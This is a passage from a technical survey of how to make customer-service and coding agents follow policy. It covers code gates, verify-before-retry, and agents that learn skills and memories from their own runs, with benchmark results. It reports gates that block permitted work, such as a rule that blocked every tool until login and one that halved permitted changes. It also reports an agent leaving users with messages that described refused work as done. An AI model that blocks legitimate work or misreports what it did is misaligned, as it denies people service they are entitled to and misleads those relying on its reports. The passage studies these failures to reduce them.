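Enforcement mattered more in the main experiment, a simulated procurement project in which users asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of the ten-step projects from the conversation alone, 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% with an instruction at each turn, and 98% when a gate also refused wrong steps. With reasoning, it completed 80%, 80%, 88% and 95%. A company with a strong reasoning model should therefore expect a smaller benefit from a gate, though it may still want one for actions it can't reverse.

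### Gates that block legitimate work

A wrong rule can do more harm in a gate than in a prompt, because a gate applies it every time, while a model can use its judgement. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model translate written policies into candidate rules for a gate, then checked the rules with a program. Of 79 candidates for the airline, 29 (37%) had structural defects, such as reading an argument that the tool doesn't have or requiring the customer's approval just to look up a flight's status. For the shop, the rule "authenticate the user first" was translated into one that blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the customer had logged in.

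Other rules are well formed but still wrong. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting gate blocked requests whenever the bill was overdue, which is the only time they should be sent. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the gate over recordings of runs that had succeeded without it. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs (95.9%). Such a replay requires no model calls and is a sensible test before any gate goes into service, whether a person or a model wrote it. However, it can't show how the agent would respond to being blocked, and a successful run may contain some actions that should have been blocked.

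After these checks, the airline gate reduced the share of writes that broke the policy from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). Compliant writes fell only from 119 to 113, so the gate removed violations without preventing much permitted work.

Some code checks do less well. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested an existing set, ToolGuard, on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4. The success rate rose from 87% to 97% when the correct outcome was to prevent a forbidden change, but fell from 43% to 21% when the agent had to complete a permitted one. An evaluation that counted only violations would not have shown this drop.

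### What the agent does after a rejection

A gate can block a wrong action, but the agent still has to find the right one. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the gates blocked the agent repeatedly, and it failed all five attempts. In another, the customer gave false information to obtain a cancellation. The correct outcome was a refusal, so the agent had little left to do once the gate had blocked the cancellation. Agents solved this task in all 16 gated attempts, whereas no ungated setup solved it more than once in 16.

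The agent also has to learn about the refusal immediately. In Zhang and colleagues' procurement test, the first version of the gate reported a refused step only on the next turn. After 70 of 86 refusals with Qwen3.6-35B, the user was left with a message that described the work as done. When the gate reported the refusal in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 cases.

A rejection both interrupts the agent and gives it information, so the improvement could come from either. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) separated the two with runtime policies, which are mostly short instructions that the harness inserts when a run reaches a state that preceded earlier failures. For example, an agent may start a server inside its own terminal session, test it and finish. The session then closes and the server stops. The policy applies when an agent is about to finish in this state, and instructs it to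 restart the server independently of the session and test it again.

The evaluation ran GPT-5.6 Terra on 14 Terminal-Bench tasks covered by the policies, with two attempts per condition. A sham policy interrupted the agent at the same moments as the real policies, but with a generic request to review its work.

| Condition | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real policy | 17 of 28 | 61% |
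| No policy | 11 of 28 | 39% |
| Sham policy | 10 of 28 | 36% |
| General instruction to verify | 11 of 28 | 39% |
| General instruction to reconsider | 12 of 28 | 43% |

The interruption alone didn't help. The real policies outperformed the sham ones by 25 points, but with *p* = 0.061 this result is suggestive, not conclusive. The agents' behaviour supports the same interpretation. With the real policies, agents took the intended corrective step in 22 of the 24 attempts that a program could classify, compared with 11 to 14 in the other conditions. But only 12 of those 22 attempts passed, because a correct procedure doesn't help an agent that can't solve the underlying problem. Agarwal and Jain co-founded the company that develops the software for running these policies, and they drew the test tasks from the same set they had used to write the policies.

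*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that combines code with a separate model. The code checks dates, amounts and other facts in the records, while the model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the change. In a single run of the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 50% without a gate, 68% with only the code checks, 57% with only the model's checks and 72% with both. Asking the agent to reconsider each write one time left the result at 50%.

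However, when gpt-oss-120b was the agent, reconsidering every write and using the full gate each raised pass^3 from 32% to 42%. Reconsidering writes is therefore enough for some agents, and because it is much easier to build, evaluations of complicated gates should include it as a comparison.

JevAct's airline results are mixed. Across six models, pass^3 rose for four, by 2 to 10 points, and fell for two, by 2 and 4 points. One task is worth 2 points, so most of these changes are small. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 72% to 76%, and the gate returned fewer than one proposal per ten of the model's runs. JevAct also can't guarantee that a forbidden write will never happen, because after two rejections the harness runs the agent's next proposal without checking it.

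### Calls that succeed but return an error

Sometimes a tool reports an error even though the action succeeded. Suppose an agent submits a payment and the bank processes it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent gets a timeout error, treats the payment as failed and submits it again, so the customer pays twice.

The remedy, verify-before-retry, is to read the current state before repeating an action whose result is uncertain. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a version in which the harness waits briefly and then looks for the payment. If the payment is there, the harness reports success. If it is definitely absent, the harness retries it. If the records are inconclusive, perhaps because the database is slow to show new entries, the harness waits and checks again.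 A record of the payment isn't enough, because a partly completed action may have left one with the wrong amount.

Each attempt also carries an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the harness repeats the request. A server that supports such keys recognises the second request and doesn't charge the customer again, even if the first payment went through just after the check.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite ran each task 25 times per condition. At the highest rate of simulated faults, the share of runs with duplicate actions fell with the method from 72% to 20% for accounts and from 76% to 20% for invoices. Success on the account task rose from 64% to 100%, but a fifth of those successful runs still contained duplicates, so the success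 rate alone is an incomplete measure of the problem.

In a separate test on the account task, agents that checked but never retried did at least as well as agents that checked and then retried. They succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for those that retried after checking. Agents that retried without checking succeeded in 58% and produced duplicates in 42%. In this small simulation, most of the benefit therefore came from checking. For a payment, stopping to ask a person may be better than trying again.

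### Guidance through a whole workflow

Checks on write actions come too late for some mistakes. When a customer's phone has no signal, a telephone company's agent should diagnose the fault, give her an instruction and then check whether it worked. She makes the changes on her own phone, so the agent may skip steps without ever proposing a write. Kang and colleagues classify 67.4% of the requirements in the airline policy as procedural, along with nearly all of those in the shop and telecom policies. A check at the moment of writing can still cover many of these, such as the requirement that the customer has confirmed. But 54% of the telecom requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with 4.7% of the airline's.

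The PolicyGuide system turns each policy into a graph of steps and decisions. Each time the customer replies, a second language model compares the conversation with the graph, finds the first step the agent hasn't completed, and advises the agent on it. The harness stores the position in the graph, so neither model has to keep track of it.

With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, average pass^4 across the three domains rose from 42% to 62%. About 70% of the gain came from telecom, which rose from 19% to 61%. The airline rose from 46% to 62%, while the shop's 2-point improvement could be due to chance. *PolicyGuard* (2026), an earlier system in which a model reads the conversation but checks only proposed writes, reached 20% on telecom, so the timing of the checks seems to explain much of the difference. Giving the agent the graph without the second model didn't improve its success at making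 permitted changes in any domain.

The guidance costs about $0.40 per conversation. PolicyGuide's blocking is weak because, after intercepting one unauthorised write, it lets further writes through until the customer's next message. For a cancellation, an airline could use the guidance for the conversation and keep a code gate for the write itself.

### Changing the tools

A company that controls its own tools can build the rule into them, as the online shop does. *Aegis* also changes what the tools return. For instance, a reservation lookup can include a line stating whether the customer may modify the booking. This addresses cases where the agent wrongly tells an eligible customer that a change is forbidden. No gate can catch this error, because the agent never proposes the change.

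*Aegis* also describes tools that return products already sorted by price, patient-record searches that report how many records remain, and customer lookups that include the orders the agent usually requests next. These changes leave the model with fewer steps and calculations. Across five benchmarks and three models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3), they raised success rates by an average of 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The gain was 7.0 points on unseen tasks, which is a fairer estimate than the 11.8 points on the tasks that had inspired the changes. The changes also lowered GPT-4.1's costs by 17%, mainly because it needed fewer turns.

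On 30 airline tasks, GPT-4.1's failures in processing tool results fell from five to two, but its rule violations stayed at three, so the improvement there didn't come from better compliance. These numbers are too small to rule out a benefit from the added checks and hints, but they suggest that an agent may break a rule even when the tool supplies the answer.

### Rules that the records can't settle

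Many rules require interpreting language. *PROBE* (2026) uses a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies. Programs can check 16 of them, such as the limit on passengers, using the database and the record of the run. The other four initially needed a language model's judgement, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a change. The share of rules that programs can check will vary between companies, and a program that can check a rule after a conversation can't necessarily enforce it before the agent acts.

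A gate that enforces an unreliable judgement can be worse than no gate. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PM-Bench, where an agent must recognise from a text when to carry out an earlier intention. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% with only the conversation and 72% with a record of its intentions. When a gate enforced a model's judgement about which intentions were due, the score fell to 55%. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of them were correct.

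Even a perfect policy check would let many mistakes through. *Think Before You Act* examined 101 incorrect airline database writes and found that 42 violated none of the policies its gate checked. For example, if a customer is allowed to cancel either of two bookings and the agent cancels the wrong one, a policy check would miss the mistake because the database doesn't record which one she wanted to cancel.

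## Deriving procedures from the agent's own runs

Skills, gates and redesigned tools all need someone who knows the job and has time to write it down. An agent that has handled hundreds of cancellation requests has left hundreds of trajectories, some of which contain a procedure that worked. Several methods turn such trajectories into stored procedures without a human author.

Methods that derive procedures from an agent's own runs follow a common cycle. The agent runs a task, and something judges the outcome. A model writes a lesson from the run, and the harness stores it. When a similar task arrives, the harness retrieves the lesson and the agent acts on it. The result may then lead to a revision of the lesson.

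Suppose the airline's agent spends ten messages discussing a refund before it opens the reservation and finds that the customer doesn't qualify. The lesson might look like this:

```
Title:       Check eligibility before discussing refunds
Description: Use when a customer asks to cancel a booking.
Content:     Read the reservation first. Establish the booking
             time, cabin and insurance before mentioning money.
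```

### Reflexion, Voyager and ExpeL

The three best-known early systems each stored something different. In *Reflexion* (2023), a model writes a short self-criticism based on the environment's feedback, which may be only a pass or fail, and the harness adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. This raised success on ALFWorld's household chores by 22 percentage points over strong baselines in 12 rounds. A later version in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) writes a new plan whenever the reward is zero and keeps only the last three.

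Reflexion works best where the agent can try again. An airline's agent usually can't, so it needs lessons that carry over to other customers.

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes a program for a task, checks whether it worked, repairs it using the game's feedback if it failed, and adds it to a growing library. ExpeL stores advice that a model draws from a whole set of training tasks and uses it on new ones. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on ALFWorld with GPT-4o and found that ExpeL did better than an agent without memory but worse than two later methods.

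### Running the task and judging the outcome

An agent can learn from practice tasks before it is deployed, or from real tasks as they arrive. ACE (agentic context engineering) supports both. ReasoningBank learns as tasks arrive, and it can also run one task five times and compare the attempts, which makes it easier to tell useful steps from incidental ones. Memp's main experiments used correct solutions from the benchmark's training set, so their results show how much good examples help. An agent would probably gain less from its own imperfect runs.

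The judge of a run can be a verifier, a language model or the environment's error messages. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, because a working agent usually has no correct answers to check against. On WebArena's shopping tasks, the model's judgments were correct 72.7% of the time. The agent's success rate was similar with simulated judges that were between 70% and 90% accurate, although it was highest with a perfect judge.

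Other methods have been more sensitive to poor feedback. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested ACE on labelling terms in financial documents, where nothing in the environment signals a mistake. DeepSeek-V3.1, learning as it worked, improved from 70.7% to 76.7% when it was given the correct answers afterwards, but fell to 67.3% when it wasn't. On AppWorld, where faulty code produces an error, ACE raised the average score by 14.8 points without being given the correct answers.

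This is a problem for the airline because a forbidden cancellation produces no error. A judge that reads only a polite conversation and a successful tool call could record the run as a success, and the next step would turn that run into a procedure.

### Writing and storing the lesson

The designer of a method must decide how much of the run to keep. Fang and colleagues gave agents either full trajectories of similar ALFWorld chores, short scripts that a model had written from those trajectories, or both. GPT-4o succeeded on 42.1% of the test tasks without memory, 56.4% with scripts, 74.3% with trajectories and 77.9% with both. The order was the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B. These trajectories were short and contained no failed attempts, so there was little to gain by summarising them.

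Memory helped less on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip planning under constraints. With both forms of memory, GPT-4o's score for common-sense requirements rose from 71.9 to 79.9, but its score for hard constraints fell from 12.9 to 9.8.

In *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), a model extracts workflows from past web tasks, and the harness adds them to the agent's memory as guidance. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes a snowball effect, in which simple workflows become parts of more complex ones. It also criticises the 2024 method for learning only from successes.

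ReasoningBank stores strategies in the format of the airline lesson above, and writes them from failures as well as successes. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its success rate from 44.4% to 42.2%. The effect of adding failures was only about four to six tasks in each system, but the opposite directions make sense because a workflow extracted from a failed run may repeat the failure, while a written lesson can include a warning against it.

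ACE keeps a long list of short items, each with an identifier and two counters that track how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. SkillOS stores each procedure as a skill file.

### Retrieving the lesson and acting on it

Most methods retrieve only a few entries. Memp and ReasoningBank convert the new task and the stored ones into numerical vectors and choose the closest matches, while SkillOS uses keyword search. ACE can put its whole list into the prompt. This costs less than it might seem to, because model providers charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. In one test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input came from the cache.

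Matching memories accurately to the task may matter less than one would expect. On TravelPlanner, GPT-4o's common-sense score was 71.9 without memory, 74.6 with randomly chosen memories, 73.4 with memories of the most similar requests, and 76.0 with memories that shared keywords. Matching made more difference to Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 59.8 with random memories and 63.4 with keyword matches. Fang and colleagues also found that retrieving more memories helped only up to a point, after which the extra text and less relevant examples lowered performance.

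With all these methods, a retrieved lesson is only advice, so a rule about irreversible actions still belongs in a gate.

### Revising what is stored

ReasoningBank only adds new entries. Fang and colleagues compared three ways of updating a memory during use and found that rewriting a retrieved memory after it had led to a failure worked better than adding every run or adding only successful runs.

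ACE makes small edits to its memory, which is a list of items. One model call draws lessons from a run, a second turns them into new or changed items, and ordinary code merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose this design because rewriting the whole memory can destroy it. For example, another method cut its notes from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step.

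Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOS*, trained a separate model, the curator, to do the revising. After each task, the curator sees the trajectory, the agent's own verdict and related skills, and it can insert, update or delete skill files. An edit's value becomes apparent only on later tasks. Training therefore uses groups of *n* related tasks, starts each group with an empty library, and rewards the curator for the agent's success on every task after the first:

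task reward = (successes on tasks 2 to *n*) / (*n* − 1)

The curator is also rewarded for valid edits, useful content and brevity. With Qwen3-8B as both agent and curator, success on ALFWorld was 47.9% without memory, 53.1% with an untrained curator and 61.2% with a trained one. A curator trained on unrelated tasks reached 57.3%. The much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an untrained curator for the same small agent, reached only 50.7%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the agent, success was 79.3% with itself as curator and 80.2% with the trained Qwen3-8B curator. Training a curator therefore seems most worthwhile for weaker agents.

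The table summarises the methods. The results come from each method's developers, except those for Agent Workflow Memory, which Ouyang and colleagues measured while testing ReasoningBank.

| Method | What it stores | Runs it learns from | How it updates | Success without → with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Self-criticism | Mainly failures | Adds a note before the next attempt | ALFWorld: +22 points |
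| Agent Workflow Memory | Workflows | Successes | Adds workflows | WebArena: 40.5% → 44.1% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 41.7% → 40.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Memp | Trajectories, scripts or both | Successes, or both | Adds, filters or rewrites | ALFWorld: 42.1% → 77.9% (GPT-4o) |
| ReasoningBank | Strategies and warnings | Both | Adds entries | WebArena: 40.5% → 48.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 41.7% → 46.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
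| ACE | Short items with counters | Both | Makes small edits and removes duplicates | AppWorld: 42.4% → 59.4% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| SkillOS | Skill files | Both | Uses a trained curator | ALFWorld: 47.9% → 61.2% (Qwen3-8B), 66.4% → 80.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The rows differ in tasks, models and source material, so the methods can't be ranked by the size of their gains. Comparing ways of storing experience requires starting from the same runs.

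### The same runs as a workflow or a skill

In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (August 2026), Jiang, Huang and colleagues derived procedures from an agent's own runs. They selected tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and took five past runs of each. They turned the same five runs into either a workflow, a cleaned-up record that preserves the flow of events, or a skill, with numbered steps, known failure modes and a final check. They varied the mix of runs from five successes to five failures, then had the agent attempt each task five more times.

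The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows success rates for some of the mixes.

| Agent and benchmark | No memory | Workflow, 5 successes | Skill, 5 successes | Skill, 1 success and 4 failures | Workflow, 5 failures | Skill, 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 44.5% | 75.5% | 71.0% | 28.4% | 51.6% |
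| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 52.5% | 72.5% | 61.7% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9% | 73.3% | 74.5% | 58.2% | 47.9% | 43.0% |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 62.3% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Gemini, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 55.2% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 42.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2% | 53.1% | 66.9% | 56.9% | 47.7% | 46.2% |

In all six rows, skills made from five successful runs scored above the baseline and skills made from five failed runs scored below it. Skills made from one success and four failures still scored above it, though by less than one point in the last row. An agent that has never solved a task may therefore do better storing nothing about it than storing a skill made from its failures.

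Workflows did unusually badly in the first row, where even those built from five successes left Codex 15 points below its score with no memory. Workflows from successes beat the no-memory baseline in four of the other five rows. On Terminal-Bench-Pro, Gemini did better with workflows than with skills in every mix that included a failure.

In 528 matched comparisons across all six mixes, agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with skills, 55.9% with workflows and 59.1% with no memory. The 6.1-point advantage of skills over workflows is probably real (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4), but their 2.8-point advantage over no memory could be due to chance. These averages include the mixes in which most or all of the runs had failed, so they understate the benefit of storing only successes.

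In Memp, by contrast, full trajectories did better than scripts, probably because the records were of higher quality. Memp's trajectories were correct solutions to household chores, whereas a terminal run can include long explorations and abandoned attempts. Agents with workflows ran out of time in 10.6% of the matched runs, compared with 4.4% for agents with skills and 1.7% for agents with no memory.

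Jiang and colleagues also hid from the skill-writing model which runs had succeeded. When three of the five runs had succeeded, hiding the labels cut Codex's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 from 78.1% to 58.7%, slightly below the baseline. This suggests that the judging step matters more than ReasoningBank's results imply, although a judge that is right 70% of the time still provides far more information than no labels. The Gemini results are harder to interpret. On the same benchmark, hiding the labels cut Gemini's success rate from 79.2% to 42.3% even when all five runs had succeeded. The instructions were also worded differently in the two conditions, which may have contributed to the drop.

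### Steadying the order of action

A language model compared the matched runs and labelled what each skill had contributed. In 65.7% of cases, the skill supplied a usable order of steps, tools or checks, which Jiang and colleagues call procedural anchoring. It supplied a fact that the agent lacked in only 4.5% of cases.

In one task, the agent had to speed up a web shop's slow checkout. The test required a response in under 800 milliseconds and checked that the page still called an outside service. Without memory, the agent's version answered in 7 milliseconds, apparently because it skipped the service. With a workflow, the agent made two requests at once but waited for both before starting a third, and the page took 915 milliseconds. With a skill that advised starting each request as soon as the information it needed was available, the agent started the third request earlier and passed at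 about 712 milliseconds. The agent probably already knew how to make requests in parallel, and the skill added guidance on when to start each one.

The failures that became rarer fit this explanation. Environment setup problems fell from 5.3% of runs without memory to 0.2% with skills, and wrong output formats fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Mistakes in the underlying algorithm hardly changed (8.3% and 7.4%). Skills also introduced a new problem, since the agent ignored or misapplied the guidance in 10.0% of runs.

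The 4.5% figure probably understates how often skills supply facts in general. The study selected tasks that the agent could already solve some of the time, which excluded those where a missing fact made success impossible. The instructions for writing skills also prohibited task-specific file paths and data. One person checked the categories of success and failure, but nobody checked the labels for what each skill had contributed.

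### Searching a larger library

In the experiments above, the agent received the skill for its task. To test retrieval, Jiang and colleagues placed each SkillsBench task's own human-written skill in a library with 4 to 99 others and recorded which skills the agents opened. Precision is the share of opened skills that belonged to the task, averaged over runs. For Gemini CLI and for Codex, now running GPT-5.4, average precision fell from 29.6% to 3.3% as the library grew from 5 skills to 100. Task success held steady, at 36.4% and 39.3%.

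Most of the fall in precision doesn't mean that the agents became worse at recognising the right skill. With 100 skills, Gemini's precision was 0.7%, but it still opened the right skill in about two-thirds of its runs. Its figures would be almost exactly the same if it had opened every skill in two-thirds of its runs and none in the rest, and its precision would then have to fall as the library grew. Codex was more selective, and its precision fell from 42.3% to 5.9%.

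When the agents named the useful skills without doing the task, their precision fell much less, from 70.0% to 63.7%. Having similar skills caused more trouble than having many. A program that matched task descriptions to skill descriptions picked the right skill 93.2% of the time from 100 mostly unrelated skills, but only 53.4% of the time when the other skills were similar. An airline with separate skills for cancelling, rebooking and refunding should therefore take particular care with their descriptions.

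The success rate may have held steady because retrieval hardly matters, or because the skills weren't helping much. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no condition without skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, however, found that success fell as conditions became more realistic.

### What a run adds to the model's knowledge

On SkillsBench, skills that models wrote from prior knowledge made agents perform slightly to considerably worse. Lin, Li and colleagues got a better result on the same benchmark by having agents attempt each task first. Their system, MUSE-Autoskill, turns a usable run into a skill, checks the skill, and records how it performs in later use. The agent then attempts the task five more times with the skill. All the agents in their study used GPT-5.5.

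| Tasks | No skill | Human-written skills | Self-created skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 tasks with a self-created skill | 74.9% | 81.2% | 85.2% |
| All 75 tasks | 47.0% | 59.7% | 53.4% |

The agent did better with its own skills than with human-written ones on the 47 tasks for which it could create a skill, but human-written skills were better across all 75 tasks. The remaining 28 tasks counted as zero in the self-created condition, which seems fair because the two no-skill averages imply that the agent also scored about zero on them without a skill. Human-written skills raised its score on those tasks to about 24%. People can therefore supply a procedure for a job the agent has never managed to do, even though the agent has no successful run of its own to learn from.

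Runs probably help because they show which of several plausible methods works in the agent's environment. A model writing from prior knowledge can list sensible approaches, but it can't identify which one the software will accept. This is consistent with the finding that skills seldom supply missing facts. The agent may already be able to perform every step but choose the right combination only some of the time, and a record of a successful run makes that choice more reliable.

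Two of MUSE-Autoskill's skills illustrate this. In one task, the agent had to build a controller for a car's cruise control, and it succeeded in two of five runs. With a skill that recorded the control equation, how to tune the settings and the required file format, it succeeded in all five later runs. Another task required a data-processing program that followed a project's unusual coding conventions. The agent worked out these conventions in only one of five runs without the skill, but succeeded in every run with it. This second skill probably did supply missing facts, which came from the environment.

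Lin, Li and colleagues did not test skills written from prior knowledge, so this explanation relies on comparing separate studies. Jiang and colleagues compared guidance written with and without experience more directly. On 26 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, Gemini succeeded 50.0% of the time without help, 47.7% with a short plan based only on the task's instructions, and 79.2% with a skill derived from successful runs. The plan had only three to five steps, so some of the difference may be due to the skill's greater detail rather than to experience. But Gemini reached 59.2% with a brief testing template based on past runs, which suggests that experience helps even when the text is short.

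The skills also helped Hermes, an agent that hadn't written them. On the same 47 tasks, Hermes scored 59.0% without skills, 64.3% with human-written ones and 82.8% with MUSE-Autoskill's. Creating a skill took a median of 364,000 tokens, and each later run used about 80,000 fewer than a run without one, so the tokens saved exceed those spent on creating the skill after about five uses.

It is uncertain how far these gains extend to new tasks, because both studies tested each skill on the task it came from, where a skill can help by recording details specific to that task. Lin, Li and colleagues inspected all 50 of MUSE-Autoskill's skill packages and found no stored answers, but some packages contained file names, folder paths or numerical ranges from the original run. Self-created skills also do not reliably beat human-written ones. On the tasks their own skills covered, Codex and Claude Code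 scored slightly lower with those skills than with human-written ones. On SkillLearnBench, a separate benchmark, MUSE-Autoskill scored 43% without skills, 48% with its own and 72% with human-written ones.

A skill derived from a successful run can also preserve a method that worked partly by luck. In one task, the agent scored 80% without a skill when controlling the temperature in a simulated building. Its skill kept a calibration routine that had suited the random noise in the original run. The noise was different in new runs, so the routine sometimes chose unstable settings, and the score fell to 20%.

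## Testing whether a memory has made the agent more reliable

An agent that does better after storing lessons may have learned from them, or it may have been lucky. It may also have begun to fail at tasks it used to handle. Comparing one run with the memory to one run without it isn't enough to tell which of these happened, so an airline that lets its agent keep a memory needs a more careful test.

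### The conditions to compare

The tester gives the agent the same tasks under four conditions, with the same model and harness each time:

1. The agent has no memory. This run is the baseline.
2. The agent has no memory again. Its results will differ from the first run on some tasks, purely by chance.
3. The agent receives raw episodes, the records of past runs, but no lessons. If it does as well as it does with lessons, writing them has added nothing except perhaps a shorter prompt.
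4. The agent has the memory under test.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used all four in *MemDev-Bench* to test memory systems for coding agents. Each test task was a real change to an open-source Python project, and the agent built its memory from earlier changes to the same project. They then froze the memory so that one attempt couldn't influence the next, and ran each test task three times. They also blocked search engines and code-hosting sites, because the agent often found the published fix when it had unrestricted web access. Without any memory, it solved 73% of the 344 tasks under the block and 93% with unrestricted access, which would have left little for a memory to improve.

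What an agent learns is partly random. If it happens to succeed at an early task, it may store a lesson that affects every later task, and in another run it may store something else. The tester should therefore repeat the whole learning process several times, starting each time with an empty memory. Testing one finished memory repeatedly measures only how much the agent's results vary when it uses that memory.

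Each learning run should also have its own random task order, because customers don't send their easy requests first. Running the no-memory agent in the same orders helps control for any changes that earlier tasks leave in the environment.

Finally, the tester should set some tasks aside before learning begins. For the airline, these could include new customers with familiar requests and one kind of request that never came up during learning. After freezing the memory, the tester can have the agent attempt each task several times and calculate both pass^k and the average success rate.

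*AgentRewind* (2026), which tests a method for recovering from mistakes, averages repeated runs of each task before comparing two conditions, because those runs still count as a single task in the analysis. When the agent has a memory, all the tasks in one learning run also share the same lessons, so a single bad lesson can lower many results together. Even 800 tasks from one learning run show only the effect of one particular memory.

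### Gain and Regression

An average success rate can stay the same while the agent gains some tasks and loses others. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measure the two separately. For task *i*, let *Bᵢ* be the majority result of three runs without memory (1 for success, 0 for failure), and let *Mᵢ,ₜ* be the result of run *t* with memory. Then, over all tasks and runs:

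Gain = P(*Mᵢ,ₜ* = 1 | *Bᵢ* = 0)

Regression = P(*Mᵢ,ₜ* = 0 | *Bᵢ* = 1)

Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent now solves, and Regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it now fails. If the agent solved a share *b* of the tasks before, its success rate changes by

(1 − *b*) × Gain − *b* × Regression.

The better the agent already is, the more Regression matters. For the memory to help, Gain must be more than four times Regression at a baseline success rate of 80%, and more than 19 times Regression at 95%.

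Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks once without memory and solves 400. The tester then runs it with memory, and once more without.

| Second run | Solved, of the 100 it had failed | Failed, of the 400 it had solved | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 30 (Gain 30%) | 26 (Regression 6.5%) | +4 |
| Without memory | 20 (20%) | 20 (5%) | 0 |

A Gain of 30% with a Regression of 6.5% is a net increase of only four solved tasks out of 500. Most of the changes in outcome are also due to chance. Suppose that, without memory, the agent always solves 360 of the tasks, never solves 60, and solves each of the other 80 half the time. Its first run solves 40 of those 80. A second run, also without memory, solves about half of the 40 it had failed and fails about half of the 40 it had solved, which produces the second row of the table.

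Compared with that rerun, the memory is associated with about 10 extra successes and 6 extra failures, but the data don't show which tasks these are. The net gain of four is also uncertain. An exact McNemar test, which *Harness the Memory* (2026) uses to compare types of memory, considers only the tasks on which two conditions disagree. For 30 wins and 26 losses, it gives *p* ≈ 0.69.

#### Chance in real benchmarks

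Chance has a similar effect in real experiments. Chen and colleagues selected 133 tasks that their agent had failed in at least two of three runs without memory. In fresh runs without memory, the agent solved 35.3% of them. The best result with any memory system was 42.6%, so a tester who had skipped the fresh runs might have credited the memory with all 42.6 points instead of about 7. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, rerunning the agent without memory produced a Regression of 9.7%, and some established memory methods did no better.

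Selecting only tasks that the agent fails repeatedly reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Chen and colleagues also looked at 68 tasks that the agent had failed in all three fresh runs, and were more confident in attributing successes on these to memory. Agents with memories or raw episodes solved them in 8% to 14% of runs. The comparison figure is 0% because the tasks were chosen for having no successes in the fresh runs, but a task that the agent solves one time in ten without memory would meet the selection criteria 71% of the time. A new set of runs without memory on these 68 tasks would have given a fairer baseline.

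*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an apparent gain that disappeared with further testing. A small coding agent solved four more of 48 tasks when it received reminders of its last finding than it did without them. Five tasks were solved only with reminders, but the agent without reminders solved all five in a second run. On 50 new tasks, the agent solved 18 with reminders and 23 without, a difference that could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.125).

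Some set-ups vary much less. *Harness the Memory* set its models to their least random output, and scores changed by at most 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1 between reruns. Running an agent twice without memory shows how much its results vary.

### Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank retested

Most published results for agents that learn from web tasks come from a single learning run, with the tasks in one order. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) repeats such tests more carefully for Agent Workflow Memory, which stores workflows from successful runs, and ReasoningBank, which stores strategies from both successes and failures.

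The experiments used the 812 tasks in WebArena, 910 tasks from VisualWebArena, which also requires the agent to interpret images, and 267 tasks from SCUBA, a benchmark of work in customer-relations software. GPT-5-mini performed the tasks and wrote the memories. It was told the true result of each task, which should have helped. Each setting had three complete learning runs, and two of the benchmarks were also run with the tasks in two shuffled orders. The table shows average success rates and lists the two shuffled orders separately.

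| Memory and task order | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.9% | 29.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, default order | 54.1% | 54.5% | 28.0% |
| ReasoningBank, default order | 56.3% | 55.6% | 31.1% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, shuffled | 49.1%, 49.8% | 52.4%, 52.9% | Not tested |
| ReasoningBank, shuffled | 49.8%, 50.7% | 56.0%, 56.4% | Not tested |

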